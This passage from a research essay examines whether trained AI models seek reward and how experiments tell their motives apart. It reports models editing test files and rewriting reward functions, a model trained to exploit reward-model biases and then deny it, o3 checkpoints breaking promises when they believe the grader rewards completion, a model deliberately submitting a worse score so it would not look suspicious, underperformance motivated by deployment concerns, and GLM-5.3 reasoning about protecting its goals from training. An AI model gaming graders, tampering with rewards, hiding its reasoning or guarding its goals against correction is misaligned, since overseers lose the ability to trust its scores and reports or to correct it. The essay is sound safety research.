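If a company deploys a reward-seeker with fixed weights and no grader, the delivered reward it pursued in training no longer exists. Cotra and Carlsmith mostly avoid this problem by assuming the company keeps scoring at least some of the model's work and updating its weights. Without that assumption, the model's behavior depends on distinctions that made little difference in training.

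Carlsmith separates the reward an episode will actually receive from the reward it would receive if the company selected it for evaluation. Suppose the company scores 1% of episodes after the fact. A plain answer would score 0.9. A more provocative answer would score 0.8 but double the chance of selection to 2%. An agent that wants reward conditional on selection gives the plain answer, which scores higher. An agent that wants actual reward, and counts an unscored episode as 0, gives the provocative answer, because its expected reward is 2% × 0.8 = 0.016, compared with 1% × 0.9 = 0.009 for the plain one.

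Carlsmith thinks training may discourage the desire for actual reward, since that desire sometimes leads the model to give up score in return for attention. Whether training does this depends on the update. A trainer that compares the selected answers with one another would discourage the provocative answer. The plain update, which multiplies by the raw score, would on average favor that answer because it turns up twice as often.

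Carlsmith also distinguishes a fixed reward process from a changeable one. A model trained in 2023 might want to behave as the 2023 graders would have liked, even in 2024, when nobody runs those graders. This is a desire for training return, and the model could satisfy it without a working grader. Or it might want a high score from whatever process will evaluate it, which gives it a reason to predict that process and perhaps manipulate it. Carlsmith expects the changeable version to be more common, because a model that kept trying to please old graders would lose reward whenever trainers changed the grading.

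The model may also act as though it were still in training. Mallen calls an agent "conditioning" if it assumes that it is in training, however strong the evidence against this, and chooses what would score best in that case. A non-conditioning agent multiplies the value it places on reward by the probability that it is in training. Suppose careful work would get a reward of 1 in training, while a lazy answer would get no reward but satisfy a minor desire worth 0.05. If the probability of being in training is 1%, the conditioning agent compares 1 with 0.05 and works carefully, while the non-conditioning agent compares 0.01 with 0.05 and gives the lazy answer.

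Training favors conditioning agents because a non-conditioning agent works less carefully whenever it mistakes training for deployment. But if the model never put the probability of being in training below 10% while trainers were updating it, both agents would always have worked carefully. Training would then not have selected between them, and their behavior would differ only after deployment.

Agents with goals further from reward have less trouble, because a goal like "the code passes its tests" means much the same in deployment as in training. An agent with that goal can keep pursuing it wherever there are tests. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen argues that this kind of difference is the reason to care about motives. Two agents can cheat on the same training tasks, but only the one that coherently wants reward has a reason to invent new ways of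 getting it when new opportunities appear.

### One general goal or many narrow drives

Fitness doesn't favor reward-seeking over a well-tuned kludge, so the case for expecting reward-seeking needs another basis. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term *implicit prior* for everything that makes a motivation more or less likely apart from the behavior it produces. The analogy is to Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis needs both a reasonable starting probability and a good fit to the evidence.

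The reason most often given for why training would select for reward-seeking is simplicity. One desire for reward can guide good performance on every task, whereas a kludge needs a suitable drive for each. This advantage grows with the variety of tasks, as in Turner's example of mazes and sonnets. If a model succeeds ten times on each of 100 kinds of task, and thinks about reward before every success, training strengthens that habit of thought 1,000 times but each task-specific habit only ten times.

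*Physics of RL* (2026) studies this effect in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by a roughly constant factor.

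This result depends on what the model learns about reward in one task carrying over to others. If thinking about unit tests and thinking about a human rater use separate computations, the 1,000 successes are split among them and the general goal loses most of its advantage. But a comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about reward may find good strategies sooner, so reward-seeking could spread because it improves quickly, even if it performs poorly at first.

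Developers might also use only a few kinds of grader, perhaps one reward model and a standard way of running tests. A handful of narrow drives could then earn the maximum reward in every training environment. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this highly plausible. They expect narrow drives to earn less than a desire for reward would mainly when a model enters a new environment where none of its drives apply, but where it can work out what would score well. The variety of graders therefore matters more than the number of tasks. Training on a million coding problems does little to separate a desire for reward from a desire to pass tests if all the problems use the same test software.

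It is also unclear how many parameters a model saves by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith points out that an advanced model already has concepts of reward, honesty and gold coins, so it only needs a pointer to whichever one becomes its goal. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, takes 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith treats this as a rough intuition, but it suggests that a slightly simpler goal may save almost no parameters.

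Speed may matter more. In another rough estimate, Carlsmith supposes that a schemer uses ten of its 10,000 steps of serial computation to work out why reward serves its distant goal. An agent that wants reward for its own sake could use those steps, 0.1% of the total, on the task. But habits are faster still, so speed may favor a kludge over both. Counting possible goals doesn't settle the matter either. Far more long-term goals than short-term ones would lead a model to seek reward, but one commenter on the selection model objected that this count means little without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

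### What fits the pressure and what training produces

The fittest motivation may never develop. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris judged that many models of the time probably finished reinforcement learning without using some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because the models had never tried them. They treat fitness as an important influence on which motivations develop, but one that other influences can outweigh.

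Carlsmith uses *slack* to mean how much training allows behavior that scores below the maximum. If an honest model scores 99 and a reward-seeker scores 100, a training run with little slack would probably eliminate the honest model, while a run with more slack might keep it.

Reducing the slack doesn't guarantee a reward-seeker, because several goals may still score equally well, as in Turner's example of the red goal. To separate a desire for anything gold from a desire for gold coins, trainers have to add situations in which the two conflict, such as a level where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins. Carlsmith takes reward-seeking seriously partly because such tests are available. Trainers can construct a case where curiosity or a desire for gold loses reward, but within training they can't construct one where wanting the episode's reward does.

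The order of events in training also matters. Suppose a model tries a crude form of cheating early on, gets caught several times and stops. A subtler form might have earned high reward, but the model no longer explores cheating. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, similarly illustrates that what a model finally learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to explore first. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their diagram will not help much in predicting motives if training depends strongly on its history in this way, because the diagram describes one typical episode rather than a long sequence of changes.

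It also leaves out how a model might change its own motives. In his later clarification, Mallen says that reflection could be the main cause of an AI's motivations. He also expects copies that share memories to develop something like a culture, much as people have acquired many desires that natural selection doesn't explain. Either process could lead a model to gain desires that training never favored or lose ones that it favored.

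Training may also change a model's beliefs instead of its desires. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers intend, and loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer to a faulty test. The updates might make it want reward, or, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, they might lead it to believe that the developers want hard-coded answers. Either resulting model would hard-code the answer in training and earn the same score. If the developers convinced each model that they didn't want hard-coded answers, while the grader kept rewarding them, the model with the mistaken belief should stop hard-coding and the reward-seeker should continue.

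## Match experiments on language models to the claims they support

Researchers can distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that has misunderstood its developers by changing what the model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, ran such an experiment in 2026. Most of the evidence people cite is of other kinds: programs that exploit faulty tests, models that edit their tests, a model that researchers deliberately trained to please reward models, and passages in which models write about their graders. These findings are evidence about different quantities, and some of them are much weaker evidence about motives than they seem.

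### Hard-coded answers

In the earlier ten-test example, the program with hard-coded answers scored highly on every quantity except intended value. At least three policies could have written that program: one with a habit of copying expected answers, one whose goal is a high score, and one whose goal is to look successful to the person who asked for the program.

These policies would act differently in other circumstances. Suppose the person normally sees only the results of the visible tests, and the model can write a general program.

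| Policy | Visible tests set the score | Hidden tests set the score | Visible tests set the score, but the person will read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of copying answers | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| Wants a high score | Hard-codes | Writes a general program | Hard-codes |
| Wants to look successful | Hard-codes | Hard-codes | Writes a general program |

Observing only the first situation can't tell us which of them is right. The habit can also be very narrow. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always tells the test software to skip difficult tests, without ever reasoning about how it is scored.

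They also describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos that doesn't fit a simple desire for the highest score. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That looks like a wish to appear successful, but a model that wanted a high score might do the same if it expected people to cancel a suspicious one.

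### Why gaming and tampering share a name

People often call hard-coding "reward hacking", and they use the same phrase for a model that rewrites its tests. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, already used it for both. They described reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the designer's objective but perverts its intent. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office:

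- If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may make new messes to clean.
- If it earns reward for using cleaning supplies, because a good cleaner normally uses a lot of them, it may pour bleach down the drain.
- If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes.

Another of their examples is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. They note that people often call this wireheading, and they class it as a form of reward hacking that is particularly hard to avoid.

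Making messes and wasting bleach are specification gaming, and interfering with the sensor is reward tampering. When the robot closes its eyes, it could be doing either. It is gaming the reward function if that function is meant to score whatever the camera shows, but tampering with the function's input if the camera is meant to measure how clean the office is.

Amodei and colleagues grouped these cases together because they were sorting accidents by cause. In each case the formal objective, as written or as built, has a solution that the designer didn't want. They also argued that no implementation can be perfectly faithful to an abstract objective if some sequence of actions would physically replace that objective. This grouping makes sense for an engineer who wants the system to do its intended task, but it is less useful for working out what an agent maximizes, because gaming and tampering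 can serve different objectives.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into "reward gaming" and "reward tampering". A better reward model can in principle prevent gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but argues that preventing it requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal, rather than a more careful objective.

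People still use "reward hacking" broadly. For example, the two "reward hackers" in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues learned to edit the files that tested them, which is tampering. Anyone who reads that a model "reward-hacked" should check whether the original grader would have given it the same score.

### Models that alter their graders

Tampering, unlike hard-coding, can separate delivered reward from training return.

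Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this in language models, found that a model altered its own reward function only very rarely. Turner cites this finding as support for his forecast. The low rate counts against the strong claim that the model wanted delivered reward above everything else and knew it could safely rewrite the function, because such a model would do so nearly every time. But the rare cases still matter, because further training could make them common.

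How strongly training reinforces a rare act of reward tampering depends on how the trainer handles the forged score. Suppose a policy rewrites its reward function once in 1,000 attempts. Honest work always scores 1, and the rewritten function returns 100. In the one-weight setup of the earlier examples, an update averaged over many attempts raises the odds of rewriting by about 10%, and the growth speeds up as the act becomes more common. If the trainer caps every score at 1, the average update doesn't change the odds.

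Tampering became routine in later work by Redwood Research, which trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, without checking how the model had produced it. Højmark and colleagues report that both models learned to get around the tasks by modifying the test files. This fits a policy that chooses as if for delivered reward, but not one that maximizes training return. As with the REALab results, it doesn't show that the models had any beliefs about reward.

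Some incidents that sound like tampering don't change the grader. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Some versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training also searched for the grading script and read it. Such information makes specification gaming easier, because the model can write a program to suit the hidden tests and may earn a very high training return.

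Amodei and colleagues proposed a direct test for tampering called a trip wire, in which designers deliberately leave a plausible weakness in the reward system and watch whether the agent exploits it. They warned that a capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and do something less obvious instead. Designers therefore learn much more when a model exploits the weakness than when it doesn't.

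### A model trained on the errors of reward models

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then tried to work out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a certain flaw in order to study it.)

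The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is out of place, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then had Llama write several answers to each question and scored each answer by how many biases it exploited. They trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, they trained it to deny all this when questioned.

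The researchers tried to remove every answer pair in which the model could have exploited five reward-model biases it had read about. After training on the remaining pairs, the model still exploited these biases more often than before. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate or recommending films, would not explain that increase. The model seems to have learned something like "do what reward models are said to prefer".

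The result depended on the training method. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practiced biases more and the held-out ones less. They suspect a flaw in how they filtered the data. Both models had read the same documents describing the graders, and both got better at exploiting the practiced biases, but only one also got better at exploiting the held-out ones.

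A further test put a new preference into a news article in the prompt and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. Anthropic's original model, based on Claude Haiku, became more selective over training, with the difference between following reward models and following others growing by 11 percentage points. In the Llama copy, the increase was small and the margins of error largely overlapped. The evidence that the model cared about reward models in particular, rather than any preference it read, is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama.

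The experiment shows that a policy can pursue what it believes graders favor. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a policy, because the researchers got the high-scoring answers by telling the model that its goal was to maximize the reward model's score and starting its private planning with a sentence to that effect. The result also doesn't show a desire for delivered reward. A model that puts chocolate in a user's hummus is doing what it thinks a grader would like, and it had no opportunity to change its score by other means.

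### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure reward-seeking in models that nobody had trained to seek reward. They tried the simplest approach, which is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader likes and see whether it obeys, but found that models can recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. Another model acted like an obedient assistant for a reward-seeking reason. It said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

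They therefore changed the models' beliefs by training instead:

1. They described a fictional world in which a grader rewards one style of code and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. A language model expanded each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what each party wanted, and not how AI models behaved, so that the trained model could not simply imitate them.
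3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

Let f be a feature such as double quotation marks, and ¬f its opposite, single ones. G stands for the grader and D for the other party, such as the developer. R is the share of answers with feature f. Then

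gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is +60 points, so the model follows the grader over the developer. The gap would be negative if the model followed the developer, and zero if it ignored both and followed its own preference, however strong.

The formula needs a second party because a model's beliefs about one party affect its beliefs about others. In early trials, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and began writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help its users might copy a grader's preference because it assumes users share it. It can't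 assume this if it believes that users prefer the opposite.

When averaging across tasks, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of those odds. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. Log-odds therefore still show a change when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time.

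### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of the network saved at some point in training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's abilities, without any safety training. The researchers used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law as a control. With six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair, every checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 separately trained copies.

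Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general. The gap in the grader's favor grew clearly on two of the four main evaluations, and results on the other two were mixed.

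The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In an evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

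| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubles the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplies them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

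The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model keep its word even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty depended heavily on who it thought was rewarding it.

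### Trained tamperers

Højmark and colleagues also measured Redwood's two models, which had learned to edit their test files. On short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents, was 33 points before Redwood's training and 86 points after. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing them would not by itself explain why gpt-oss-120b now followed the grader's preference in loops. Its training seems to have produced a broader tendency to satisfy graders. The smaller rise in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that the training had a weaker effect on this model. The documents also described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have had less influence on a model from another company. Whatever the reason, the two models had learned the same kind of tampering but differed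 greatly in how much their beliefs about the grader affected their behavior.

### Models with known loyalties

A measurement that always pointed to the grader would be useless, so the team checked theirs on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that party and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though it had always wanted to please that party, and trained it on the result.

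On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right loyalty in all three versions. The version loyal to the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor when users were the opposing party. The measurement did less well on the other three evaluations, where the version loyal to users slightly favored the grader.

The researchers blame that version of the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and in a separate check, loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. The gaps did move toward users compared with the original model. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the validation supports comparisons between versions of a model, such as the finding about o3's training, better than it supports any absolute ranking of loyalties.

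### Objections to the measurement

Training on some 20 million tokens of documents creates a new model, while the conclusions are about the old one. One visible side effect was that the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of honesty documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the topic more salient. Subtracting one copy's results from the other's removes any side effect that both share, but not one that depends on which party held which view. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the old and new models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

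The authorities in the documents are also partly invented. An automatic grader could quite plausibly reward consistent quotation marks, but it is less plausible that OpenAI's leaders consider them a matter of core values, as they do in one document. A model might follow the grader because it believed only the claim about the grader, which could make the absolute gaps too large. The researchers reply that differences between documents cannot explain changes from one checkpoint to the next, because every checkpoint received the same documents. That seems right unless training also changed which documents the model believed.

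A gap near zero is hard to interpret. On a new model, it might mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that it didn't recall the implanted facts during the task. Models that could recite these facts when asked often failed to recall them in the middle of a complex task, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times. More capable models may also notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

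The evidence for the rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures for broken promises don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The measurement also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, as the researchers acknowledge. An experiment could distinguish them by keeping the grader's preferences fixed and changing what the model believes about the grader's power over its future.

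The models in the coding-style and honesty tests had no way to alter a score, so a model whose goal was delivered reward would show the same gap as one whose goal was a high score from an untampered grader. The results are good evidence that some models act on beliefs about a grader, but they don't bear directly on Turner's predictions, which require attempts to influence the reward signal.

### What models write about their graders

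Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. In one evaluation, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should please the grader, and it answered 4.

The researchers chose that example for effect, but they also measured how often such behavior occurred. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have occurred without written reasoning about graders.

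In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) traced such reasoning through the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tasks. Reasoning about oversight in general also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one evaluation the share of reasoning that discussed oversight grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

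The model's writing was often a poor guide to its behavior. In an evaluation that tests whether a model will give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, the model wrote more and more about oversight and what the environment might reward as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Its wording was also hard to interpret. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so a reader can't always tell whether a sentence about maximizing reward refers to the number in the trainer or a rater's opinion. It also used "Redwood", the name of a research organization, for many things connected with deception or testing.

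Other passages may reflect instrumental motives. In one evaluation, the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment. Over training, remarks about being evaluated became much more common in this test, but not in a version where a *low* score prevented deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that when the final o3 underperformed on this test, it did so at least partly out of concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities. They still conclude that such reasoning may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

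Later training can change a model's stated reasoning and its behavior together, which leaves it unclear what happened to the motive. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, reasoning about oversight in the report-falsification test fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The two researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or learned to keep quiet about its reasons.

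The model trained on reward-model errors shows that the second possibility is real. Before its last stage of training, it readily explained when questioned that it was exploiting the biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that after that stage it almost never admitted this, although it exploited the biases as much as before. A model's silence about reward is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't care about reward.

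Researchers can sometimes detect thoughts about graders that a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. The suppression result is better evidence than a transcript that the representation affects what the model does, but it doesn't show whether the model wants reward or uses its knowledge of graders to work out what the task requires.

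In October 2026, Apollo Research reported another kind of reasoning in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), the model occasionally considers, unprompted, that training might reinforce its current actions and so shape future models. It sometimes decides against a bad action for that reason. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reasoning about graders and reward during reinforcement learning.

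GLM-5.3 resembles the agent in Turner's maze that stays away from the blueberry because eating it would change its tastes. An agent that wanted only the current episode's reward would have no reason to think this way, so the transcripts are some evidence of concern for what happens after the episode. GLM-5.3 seems to protect goals it believes its developers share. The same reasoning could protect goals they don't share, and the model might then seek reward during training purely to avoid being changed. But the model may be repeating ideas about AI training from its training data. To find out whether the reasoning affects what the model does, researchers would have to change its beliefs about training and see whether its actions change.

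The table compares these findings with the four quantities. "Fits" means a policy pursuing the quantity could have behaved this way, and "counts against" means it would probably have behaved differently, assuming it understood its situation.

| Finding | Delivered reward | Stored reward | Training return | Intended objective | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test answers | Fits | Fits | Fits | Counts against | Habit, desire for a score, or wish to look successful |
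| Edited test files in Redwood's models | Fits | Fits if the record copies the altered score | Counts against | Counts against | Whether beliefs about reward caused the edits |
| Rare changes to the reward function in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Rare cases fit, but the low rate counts against a dominant desire | Same, if the record copies the altered score | Rare cases count against | Rare cases count against | Whether further training would make the changes common |
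| Exploited reward-model errors | Fits, but no chance to tamper | Fits, but no chance to tamper | Fits, for the graders in the documents | Counts against | Whether ordinary training produces such a policy |
| Large grader gap in late o3 and the trained gpt-oss-120b | Fits, but no chance to tamper | Fits, but no chance to tamper | Fits, for the grader the model believes in | Counts against | Terminal or instrumental motive |
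| Written reasoning about reward | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Which quantity "reward" names, and whether the reasoning guides the action |
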